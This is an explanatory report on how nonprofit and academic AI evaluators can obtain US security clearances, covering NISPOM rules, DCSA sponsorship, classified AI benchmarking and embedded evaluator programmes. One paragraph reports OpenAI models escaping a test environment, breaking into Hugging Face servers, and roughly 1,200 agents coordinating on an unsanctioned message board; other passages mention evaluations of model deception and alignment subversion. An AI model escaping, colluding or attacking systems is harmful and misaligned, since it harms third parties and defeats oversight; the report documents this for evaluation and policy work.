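# How Nonprofit and Academic AI Reviewers Can Get Security Clearances, and Why Few Do

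## How security clearances work for people and organisations

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person or an organisation is eligible to receive information it keeps secret for national security reasons. In the United States, someone outside government who wants to read a classified document usually needs a personnel clearance for themselves and a facility clearance for their employer, which applies to the organisation rather than to a building. The government grants clearances to meet a need of its own, so people can't get one first and find a use for it later, as they can with a driving licence. It ends an organisation's clearance once that need has gone.

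Most of the rules for people outside government are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The programme dates from January 1993, when an executive order set up a single system for protecting classified information in private hands. Despite its name, it also covers educational institutions and any other non-government body that receives classified information. The rule's term "contractor" therefore includes a university or charity with a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, handles most facility clearances. According to its *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), joining the programme is voluntary, but an organisation that doesn't join gets no classified information.

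### Levels and special categories

Officials classify information according to the harm a leak could do. Information is Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Few people hold this power. Under Executive Order 13526 (official text on govinfo), only the President, the Vice President, or an agency head or other official designated by the President can delegate authority to classify at Top Secret. Contractors' employees cannot classify information that isn't already classified, but they must copy the markings when they restate classified material in a new document. A reviewer who draws on a Secret source will therefore probably produce a Secret report.

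Eligibility at one level covers the levels below it. It does not automatically cover certain special categories, and two of these matter here.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes, and people may handle it only within control systems that the Director of National Intelligence establishes. These controls are separate from the classification levels, although SCI is often described as a level above Top Secret. A person with Top Secret eligibility still needs a further decision from the authority that controls the information to access SCI.

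Nuclear information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grant "access authorisations" where other agencies grant clearances. An L authorisation lets a person with an official need see ordinary national security information up to Secret, but data on nuclear weapons and materials (Restricted Data) only at Confidential. A Q authorisation extends to Top Secret information and to Restricted Data at every level. L requires the same tier of background investigation as Confidential and Secret clearances, and Q requires the same tier as Top Secret clearance and SCI access.

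### Eligibility and access

A security clearance establishes eligibility for classified information but does not by itself give access to it. In the Code of Federal Regulations, a personnel clearance is an administrative determination that an individual is eligible for classified information up to a stated level. A facility clearance is the same kind of determination about an organisation. Access is the actual "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of the information.

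The step from eligibility to access has exact conditions. Under section 117.10(a)(1)(iii) of the NISPOM, a contractor may show an employee classified information, at or below the level of the contractor's own facility clearance, if the employee has

1. a valid need-to-know for that information,
2. a favourable government decision on eligibility at the appropriate level, and
3. a signed nondisclosure agreement.

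Outsiders tend to underrate the need-to-know condition. Someone who already holds the information must determine that the recipient requires it to perform work essential to a classified contract or programme. Expertise does not satisfy this test, and neither does a sound argument that the public would benefit if a particular expert saw the information.

Under section 117.9(a)(4), neither a contractor nor its employees may have access to classified information until the government has found the organisation itself eligible. Suppose an engineer with Top Secret eligibility leaves a defence firm for a nonprofit that has no facility clearance. The government may well be able to reuse her old investigation later, but for now she cannot see classified information through her new job, however good her record, because the nonprofit has not been found eligible.

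An organisation with a facility clearance needs separate approval of its safes, rooms and procedures before it can keep classified material on its premises. It must also limit its requests for staff clearances to the minimum number of people the work requires. The NISPOM forbids contractors to build up "a cache of cleared employees" for future use.

Agencies often want a background check on anyone who will work in their offices or hold a sensitive post. DCSA tells newly sponsored companies that this is not a clearance requirement, and confusing the two can cause an application to fail. An organisation qualifies for a facility clearance only if its employees need access to classified information at the level requested.

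### Who decides what

The contracting agency first decides whether the work requires classified information. (This is the part of a government agency that awards the contract or agreement, and the rules call it the "government contracting activity".) If the work does require it, the agreement is a "classified contract", even if its full text is public. The term also covers licences, grants and other agreements.

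The *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), sets out what the contracting agency must then supply. ISOO is part of the National Archives and oversees the whole programme. The agency must put a standard security clause in the contract and attach a specification, which states the classification level, any special categories, where the contractor will see or store the material, and which officials can interpret the instructions. Only the contracting agency provides guidance on what is classified, so a contractor that is unsure whether a finding is classified has to ask the agency.

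A different body decides whether the organisation is fit to receive the information. Five departments and offices have this authority: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The rules call them "cognizant security agencies", shortened here to "security agencies". Other agencies cannot run their own systems and must sign an agreement with the Defense Department, which then acts for them. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, is one of these other agencies. If the centre wanted an outside group to see classified material under a contract, the Defense Department would ordinarily decide on that group's facility clearance.

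In practice that means DCSA. Its *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* says that the agency processes, issues and monitors facility clearances for both companies and academic institutions. DCSA also investigates most applicants for personnel clearances. But it cannot create the need for a clearance, and it does not choose who gets the contract.

An organisation must have a facility security officer, who must be an employee and a US citizen with a personnel clearance as high as the organisation's facility clearance. The officer supervises the protective measures, checks employees' paperwork and deals with DCSA. The organisation must also have a senior management official, who stays accountable for the whole operation, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. In a small organisation, one person can fill more than one of these roles.

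### From contract to first document

Suppose an eighty-person firm writes radar software and has never done classified work. The Air Force wants it to adapt the software to recognise a new kind of aircraft, and the Air Force's information about that aircraft is classified Secret. The firm plans to hire an engineer for the job.

The Air Force contracting office writes the security clause and the specification, and then sponsors the firm, which cannot apply for itself. DCSA checks the request and sends the firm a welcome email. Under the handbook, the firm has 20 days from that email to upload its legal documents and forms. Its key managers have 45 days from the same email to submit their personal questionnaires, and their fingerprints must follow within another 14 days. The handbook is from 2021, but the 20-day and 45-day deadlines were still in use in March 2025, when DCSA's deputy assistant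 director for entity vetting briefed companies with the slides *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025). FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence.

These deadlines apply to the firm, not the government. DCSA has to examine the firm's foreign ties, meet its managers and wait for their investigations to finish. It warns of significant delay if the managers don't already hold clearances. DCSA may issue an interim facility clearance once it has ruled out unresolved foreign influence and the managers have at least interim clearances. It can issue the final clearance only once every essential manager has a final clearance at the right level.

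The Air Force can award the contract in the meantime. ISOO allows agencies to do this as long as the firm does not start on the classified parts, so the firm can hire staff and write unclassified code for months.

Next, the firm requests an investigation of the engineer. Firms normally do this only for people already on the payroll, but it can start before her first day if she has accepted a written offer in writing and the job will begin within 45 days of the government finding her eligible. She shows the security officer her passport or birth certificate and fills in Standard Form 86, the government's long questionnaire for national security positions, online. The security officer reviews her answers only for completeness and may not share them with anyone else in the firm. Investigators check her history through records and, where necessary, interviews, and the government weighs the results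 under its national guidelines. If nothing adverse turns up early, she may receive temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, while the full investigation continues.

Once she is eligible, she signs the nondisclosure agreement with the government, not her employer. A witness signs on the same date. If she refuses to sign, the firm must deny her access and report the refusal.

The last remaining requirement is need-to-know. The firm's project lead, who has been cleared for longer, holds two Secret annexes, one describing the aircraft's radar signature and the other describing where the Air Force expects to encounter it. The engineer needs the signature data to write the recognition code but doesn't need the locations, so the lead arranges for her to see only the first annex, although she is eligible for both. Because the firm has no approval to store classified material, she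 reads it at an Air Force office, some time after the contract was signed and quite possibly long after she was hired.

The firm goes through much of this only once. Its facility clearance stays in force while it has classified work, though DCSA can terminate it if that work ends. The firm can use the clearance for later contracts at the same level or below, and another security agency should not repeat the vetting, so the next agency with a similar project will find a supplier ready to start. The firm may not use the clearance in its advertising, but it can say in a job advertisement that a post requires one.

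### The outside reviewers

The reviewers in this report instead test AI models that they did not build, looking for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or behaviour that the developer has missed. Some work for nonprofit evaluation organisations such as METR, which measures AI models' ability to carry out long, difficult tasks on their own. Others belong to university groups, where the university or some part of it, rather than the laboratory's own team, would ordinarily need the facility clearance. Still others are independent academics, whom a developer or an agency may consult for their knowledge of a single subject, such as virology or network security.

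For a long time, few nonprofit and academic AI reviewers had much reason to think about clearances. That has begun to change as some government testing has moved into classified settings, most visibly since Executive Order 14409 on AI cybersecurity and frontier models (the most capable AI systems), which Edwards (2026) reported in June in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*.

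In principle, nonprofit and academic reviewers can qualify under the NISPOM, because its definition of an eligible "entity" includes associations, societies and institutions, and a grant can count as a classified contract. But the radar firm started with a government customer that needed the firm's staff to read classified material, while an outside reviewer typically starts with a question about a model and has no such customer. Many reviewers also lack security staff and managers willing to go through vetting, and they can't expect the series of later contracts that makes the effort worthwhile for a defence company.

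## Which AI safety reviews need a clearance

Most reviews of AI models need no clearance, because reviewers mainly want to see material that belongs to the model's developer, and a company's secrets are not classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also concern certain subjects, such as intelligence, weapons of mass destruction and the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. A developer's training data, source code and unreleased models normally don't meet the first condition, however valuable or dangerous they are. The developer protects them with contracts and physical security, and can generally decide who sees them.

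### What a developer can show without asking the government

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how much access a private agreement can give reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the material could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Those may be good reasons to keep the material from the public, but they don't make it classified.

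OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors during training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data, according to a Chinese television report in TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* ("OpenAI brings in four independent organisations for AI safety assessments").

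OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. A clearance would not help with this complaint, because OpenAI could widen access without consulting any agency, and Top Secret eligibility gives an assessor no stronger claim to its source code.

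Outside reviewers have already used private agreements to investigate matters that sound like government business. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing about government secrecy, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and published their analysis on 26 August. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could share the transcripts because they were its own records.

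Earlier in the year, in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). So if a developer agrees, a reviewer with no clearance can examine unreleased models, their reasoning, the code and data behind them, the company's own safety tests and the logs of a serious incident.

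Some material inside a developer's offices is still off limits to an embedded reviewer. Developers also do classified work for defence and intelligence agencies, and that work stays classified wherever they do it. So does a classified government assessment of a developer's own model. To see either, a reviewer needs the eligibility, nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know that the NISPOM requires, which the developer can't waive. Most of the developer's own staff can't see this material either.

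### What Executive Order 14409 makes classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3, the part that matters to reviewers, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework. They had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, among other bodies.

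Section 3(a) first requires "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. There is no stated reason for classifying it, but a likely one is that realistic hacking tests could reveal which software weaknesses the government knows about and which techniques it uses. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at hacking would not meet the definition.

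The agencies then use the benchmark to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. An outside group can measure how well a model hacks, but it cannot tell from public information whether the result reaches the threshold.

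Section 3(b) covers the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against leaks by insiders. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release.

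The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as its example. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A safety nonprofit could argue that finding a model's flaws serves the same purpose, but the order does not reserve a place for evaluators. It also does not settle whether a reviewer already working in the developer's offices would count as someone to whom the model has been released. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

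Section 3 mentions researchers only once, where it directs the agencies to develop the benchmark while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This gives officials a basis for sharing results outside government, and a reviewer asking for them can fairly cite it. But the clause doesn't mention the test questions behind the assessments, set a deadline or specify which researchers it means, and it leaves officials to judge what is appropriate. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce any part of the order in court. The clause also doesn't exempt researchers from the NISPOM, so officials who wanted to share a classified assessment with METR would still have to get METR and its staff cleared or write an unclassified version.

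It isn't clear who decides what is appropriate, but the decision about sharing probably belongs to all the agencies that run the benchmark. The sentence after the sharing clause gives the NSA director "such a determination". The only thing the preceding sentence has the agencies "determine" is the threshold, so the director's power probably concerns which models count as covered. The wording also allows the reading of Senator Ted Budd, who took the order to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

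Trusted-partner status is permission to use a particular product early. It is not a security clearance, although people may speak of partners being "cleared" to use a model. The government has also restricted models without classifying them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which led the company to suspend two models worldwide. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, came back at first only for trusted partners, according to Protect Democracy, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of partners at the administration's request, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reported. An academic who couldn't test either model that month lacked permission from the developer or the government, which a clearance would not have provided.

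### CAISSI's testing and its missing reports

The government's main civilian body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI does some of its testing in classified environments. The test questions, the results and the comparison with what intelligence agencies know may all be classified, and an outsider needs a clearance to check any that are. Testing a model there does not make the model itself classified, and the developer can still show it to anyone else.

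The centre also used to publish evaluations, including two rounds, in September 2025 and May 2026, on the capabilities and security weaknesses of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing until the executive order was in operation, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing, a small tracking site, says the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations. In a letter of 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

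By November the centre had still not resumed. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this will politicize the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more money and influence.

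The instruction to stop publishing did not classify the centre's work, and some of its unpublished evaluations may contain nothing secret. A reviewer who wants one of those needs an official willing to release it, rather than a clearance. Even before the halt, the public didn't see everything. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements for access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made no provision for public transparency about the testing.

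Officials could open more of this work to uncleared reviewers by separating out the classified material. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), U.S. senators asked the administration how it decides that a model is risky enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". If CAISSI wrote its evaluations the same way, uncleared reviewers could check much of the method, and only the annex would require a clearance.

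### The framework and the Protect Democracy suit

It can be hard for an outsider even to find out whether a government document is classified, as with the framework for reviewing models. The executive order describes the benchmark as classified but does not describe the framework that way. On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and suggested that it was unclassified, but declined to describe its contents. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration went through a draft the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies.

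Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access to models. It said in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information, the benchmarks or the thresholds.

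The science office answered quickly with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages showed little except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

A flat refusal came on 30 October, although the administration had struck an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The National Cyber Director's office, writing for all four defendants, reported 30 relevant records with 60 pages between them and withheld every page. It had to supply an index describing what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the entries:

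- A seven-page document dated 31 July with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. The government identified this as the record on the framework's legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners for a covered model. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists.

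The government relied partly on Exemption 1 for the framework and the messages, but not for the draft order. That exemption protects only national security information that officials have properly classified. So by October the government considered at least part of a document classified, though an official had seemed to call it unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely, or somebody may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a record after receiving a request for it, if a senior official directs this document by document. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't exactly match the wording for Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

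The claim is odder for the messages, because if they were classified when officials sent them, the recipients at the AI companies needed clearances and a secure system to read them on. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims, so the government's view may not stand. Until a court decides, a reviewer should assume that the framework's text is unavailable, and should not accept a copy from an AI company employee because of what an official told reporters in August. It is safer to ask the agency that wrote a document whether it is classified, and to get the answer in writing.

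### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons data are an exception to the rule that only government information can be classified. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without any official decision. The government has long maintained that this applies even to data that private citizens work out themselves, but the courts have never settled the point. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing a hydrogen bomb article based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. In theory, a reviewer who got a chatbot to produce details of a bomb design could create Restricted Data on a university laptop.

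Grading a model's answers is a more practical difficulty. A physicist without a clearance can see whether a model refuses to discuss warhead design, but if it answers, she can't tell whether the answer would work, because the correct answer is classified.

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment, where the agency's specialists tested whether it could add to nuclear risks. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's ordinary engineers could work with it. Anthropic and the agency then built a filter to tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that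 the filter had been right 96% of the time in early tests. An outside reviewer without a clearance could test the filter but could not check whether the list covers the right subjects.

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Agencies do classify their own information about biological and chemical weapons, such as intelligence on another country's programme, and only cleared people can run a test that compares a model's answers with that intelligence. But much of the relevant science is in open journals and university laboratories, and a virologist can judge many of a model's answers from her own knowledge. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. The main dangers in this kind of review are that the findings might help someone do harm, or that the work might break biosafety or export rules. Reviewers don't need a clearance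 to manage these risks, though they need to be careful and sometimes need a lawyer.

### A test for reviewers

Before looking for a sponsor, a reviewer can ask three questions about each piece of evidence that the review depends on.

1. **Who created it?** Material from the developer, the reviewer or the open literature is normally unclassified, with nuclear weapons data as the main exception. If an agency created it, or paid someone to, the reviewer should ask that agency whether it is classified.
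2. **Who holds it?** If the developer holds its own material, a private agreement is enough. A developer that holds a classified government document can't share it on its own authority. If an agency holds something unclassified, the reviewer needs the agency's consent or a records request.
3. **Which question can't be answered without it?** The reviewer should write that question down and then try to answer it using only unclassified evidence. If the answer would be just as useful, the review doesn't need a clearance.

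A university group specialising in network security does not need a clearance to test whether a new model is dangerous in the hands of criminals, even if the NSA has tested the same model in secret. The group can build a copy of a hospital's computer network, give the model a hacker's tools and count how often it gets in. The developer can provide early access under a contract, and the group owns its test and results.

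The group might instead want to know whether the NSA was right to leave the model off its list of covered frontier models. For that it would need the threshold and probably the benchmark. The government created and holds both and has classified them, so the group can't get them through an agreement with the developer. It should first ask the NSA for an unclassified summary, citing the sharing clause in section 3(a), and consider clearances only if the summary leaves out something the group's conclusion depends on.

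## Finding an agency or contractor willing to sponsor the review

If the unclassified summary that the university group requested from the NSA leaves out too much, the group still can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under section 117.9(a)(10) of the NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, an organisation needs a sponsor, which must be a contracting agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can act at any stage of a contract or agreement where the organisation needs to see classified information to take part, including while organisations are still competing for the work.

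A cleared contractor can sponsor only an organisation that it needs for classified government work, usually as a subcontractor. Sponsorship therefore always depends on an agency that wants the work done. For most AI reviewers, finding that agency is harder than any of the paperwork that follows.

### What counts as a government need

Section 117.9 makes an organisation eligible only "to meet a legitimate [US government] or foreign government need". The rule doesn't define "legitimate", but the surrounding conditions make the test fairly clear. An agency must have work it wants done, and the organisation must need classified information to do it. The security agency must also judge that the access is consistent with national security interests.

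Philanthropic funding doesn't meet this test. A foundation can pay a nonprofit to study whether AI models could attack power grids, but the foundation is not an agency and its interest in the answer is not a government requirement. If an agency wanted the same study and the nonprofit needed secret data for it, the agency could sponsor the nonprofit even if the foundation paid.

Even a developer with a facility clearance can sponsor an outside reviewer only if the reviewer needs classified access to help it perform a government contract. For example, a cleared developer with a contract to adapt a model for a military intelligence network could sponsor an outside tester who needs to see some of the classified material, but it couldn't use that contract to get METR cleared for a review of its consumer chatbot.

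A review justified by public interest is the hardest to get sponsored, because the test is whether the government needs it. The public may have an excellent reason to want an independent check of where the NSA set its threshold for covered frontier models, but officials who are happy with the threshold may see no need for one. In effect, the officials whose work is in question can decide whether anyone outside sees the evidence. Another agency might want the check and sponsor the reviewer, but someone who holds the NSA's information would still have to determine that the reviewer has a need-to-know. A member of Congress can ask for a review but can't sponsor the reviewer.

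A foreign government can also start the process for an American organisation if a security agreement allows it. That might help a reviewer working for an allied government's AI institute, but it wouldn't entitle the reviewer to American test results.

### What the sponsor sends to DCSA

Reviewers usually need to persuade the programme manager whose work the review would help. Under the Air Force's contracting rule on the *Responsibilities of Contracting Officers*, a contracting officer determines whether a contract may require access to classified information, but relies on programme managers and others who know the work. The contracting officer then files the sponsorship request through DCSA's online system.

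According to the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), the manual for agencies that use the department's security services, a request should contain:

- contact details for the sponsor and the organisation
- the level of clearance required
- a justification that describes the tasks requiring classified access
- any need to store classified material
- anything the agency knows that might count against the organisation, or a statement that it knows of nothing.

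The usual evidence for the justification is DD Form 254, the specification that an agency attaches to a classified contract. The form is normally unclassified, and any classified instructions go in a separate supplement. Wagner (2019), a DCSA specialist, told companies in *Facility Clearance Process* that DCSA also expects a statement of work if the agency has already awarded the contract. Wagner advised sponsors to make the need for access obvious and to explain how staff will use the classified information.

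A vague statement of work could easily cause an AI reviewer's request to fail. If an agency asks a nonprofit to "advise on AI safety", DCSA has no reason to think that anyone needs access to classified information. The need is much clearer if the agency asks it to examine a set of classified hacking tests, compare them with the results for three named models and report whether the tests understate what the models can do. The reviewer probably knows best how to describe that work, so it should offer to write the first draft of the statement.

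Reviewers should also read DD Form 254 to see how it affects publication. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026), which reprints the Defense Department manual with additions, requires the agency to approve the public release of any unclassified information related to the classified contract. The form sets out how the agency will review such material. A nonprofit that signs without negotiating these terms may need permission to publish even unclassified findings.

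### Why DCSA turns requests down

DCSA first checks whether the organisation really needs classified information to perform the work, according to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*. In December 2019, Wagner said that DCSA was processing more than 2,500 requests a year and issuing about 1,200 clearances. She gave these common reasons for rejection:

- The DD Form 254, the online request or the company's details contained errors or contradictions.
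- The work did not involve classified information. This was often a service contract or an IT job that called for an eligible person but gave that person nothing classified to see.
- The sponsor applied during the competition, although bidders did not need classified information to bid.
- A contractor sponsoring a subcontractor had not obtained the agency's authorisation where the security requirements called for it.

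When DCSA changed its procedures on 1 March 2023, its *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) reported a 53% rejection rate for sponsorship packages, which went through an average of 1.93 submission cycles. After DCSA accepts their sponsorship, organisations submit a package of legal documents and forms. These packages had a 70% rejection rate and averaged 2.5 cycles. DCSA wanted to reduce both rates to about 15%. The figures are more than three years old, and given the average number of cycles, many of the rejected packages must have been accepted later. Even so, a reviewer should expect DCSA to reject the sponsor's first submission.

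Since that change, DCSA has returned incomplete requests with an explanation and a deadline. If the sponsor resubmits without fixing the problem, DCSA removes the request from its queue and the sponsor has to start again. The reviewer can do little at this point except press the sponsor. DCSA tells the reviewer about the rejection but refers it to the sponsor for details.

AI reviewers could easily run into the second of these problems. Suppose CAISI invites an academic to test an unclassified model at its offices and wants a background check before giving her a pass. Needing that check gives CAISI no grounds to sponsor her organisation, and under the Defense Department's manual the agency pays for such checks itself. Wagner also pointed to Executive Order 12968, which bars requesting eligibility for access to classified information solely so that an employee can enter or move around a controlled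 area, if the employee doesn't need that information and can be prevented from accessing it.

An academic reviewer whose own work is unclassified will still overhear secret results if the only suitable computers are in a room where analysts discuss those results all day. The agency may then have to sponsor her organisation, and it should explain why on DD Form 254.

### No contract without a clearance?

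Small defence companies have long complained that they need a classified contract to get a clearance and a clearance to win a classified contract. In *DARPA’s BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation*, Chang reports that Tim Lockhart, an adviser to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), called this a catch-22.

The rules allow an agency to award a classified contract before the winner has a clearance, as the Air Force did with the radar firm. If an organisation's clearance will come too late for one competition, the Department of Defense manual lets an agency ask DCSA to keep processing it, provided the organisation didn't cause the delay and is likely to take part in classified negotiations within the next 12 months. The Department of the Air Force also says that lacking a clearance isn't enough reason to exclude an organisation from a competition, as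 long as the organisation is eligible and willing to go through the process promptly.

In practice, the time a clearance takes can still keep an uncleared nonprofit from winning a contract. If bidders don't need classified information, DCSA processes only the winner for a clearance, so the nonprofit has to beat rivals who could start the classified work immediately. If bidders do need it, the agency can sponsor them during the competition, but they can't see the classified papers until they are cleared, which may not happen before the bid deadline. DARPA's *BRIDGES* estimated that a Secret facility clearance should take four to six months, and higher levels longer.

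Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with a covered frontier model before the trusted partners receive it. Even if a sponsor requests a reviewer's clearance on the first day, it will almost certainly not be granted within the 30 days. The reviewer therefore needs to be cleared before the model arrives to take part in classified testing during that time. This probably requires a standing agreement that covers a series of models.

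Outsiders also struggle to propose solutions to problems they aren't allowed to know about. DARPA designed BRIDGES, a 30-month pilot that began in March 2023, partly to deal with this. Companies sent proposals of about four pages, and DARPA sponsored the ones it chose and brought them into a consortium led by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Members received $50,000 a year and met officials in classified sessions, but they had to win a separate classified contract to keep their clearances after the pilot. Nineteen companies took part, and their clearances were due to last through September 2026.

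The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, is now trying something similar. DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026) reported on 10 September that the unit would soon invite companies to apply. The unit planned to sponsor those it approved and hold their clearances for more than a year, so they could learn what the military wanted before winning a major contract. DCSA's chief operating officer said a new process for such companies was five to six times faster, partly because DCSA now carries out steps in parallel.

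These schemes show that the government can clear an organisation before it has an ordinary classified contract, but their designers had commercial suppliers in mind. BRIDGES was open to small businesses and "nontraditional" defence contractors. Federal rules require a small business to operate for profit, so a nonprofit couldn't have qualified as one, but it might have qualified as nontraditional. The Defense Innovation Unit is looking for startups with products to sell. An evaluator could argue that testing is as useful to the military as other products, but it would have to find a topic that called for testing.

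The Defense Department also does not always require a company to have a facility clearance. Under its *Enhanced Security Program to Support the DoD Innovation Initiative* (2022), part of the department can sponsor a company's staff for access to Secret information through a memorandum of agreement. The staff may see that information only at government sites or on the premises of cleared contractors.

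### Contracts, grants and research agreements

A reviewer can get a sponsor without selling the government a service. A grant can also carry a classified requirement, and section 117.2 of the NISPOM specifically mentions cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which federal laboratories use for joint research. BRIDGES used an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement that falls outside the normal procurement rules. The Department of the Air Force requires a DD Form 254 for classified agreements of this kind.

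| Agreement | Usual purpose | Who pays the reviewer | Main difficulty for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | To buy work for the agency's own use | The agency | The agency sets the question |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | To support a public purpose | The agency | The research may not need any classified information |
| CRADA | To do research jointly with a federal laboratory | The reviewer or its donors | The work must fit the laboratory's mission |
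| Other transaction | To develop research or prototypes | Often the agency, sometimes with a contribution from the reviewer | The agency needs legal authority to use one |

A procurement contract is the easiest arrangement to explain to DCSA, because the agency has decided that it needs the work and is paying for it. It is also the least comfortable choice for a group that values its independence. A grant gives the group more freedom to choose its methods, but grants are mainly meant to support the recipient's work, not to get something for the agency. The agency would therefore have to explain carefully why the project needed access to classified information.

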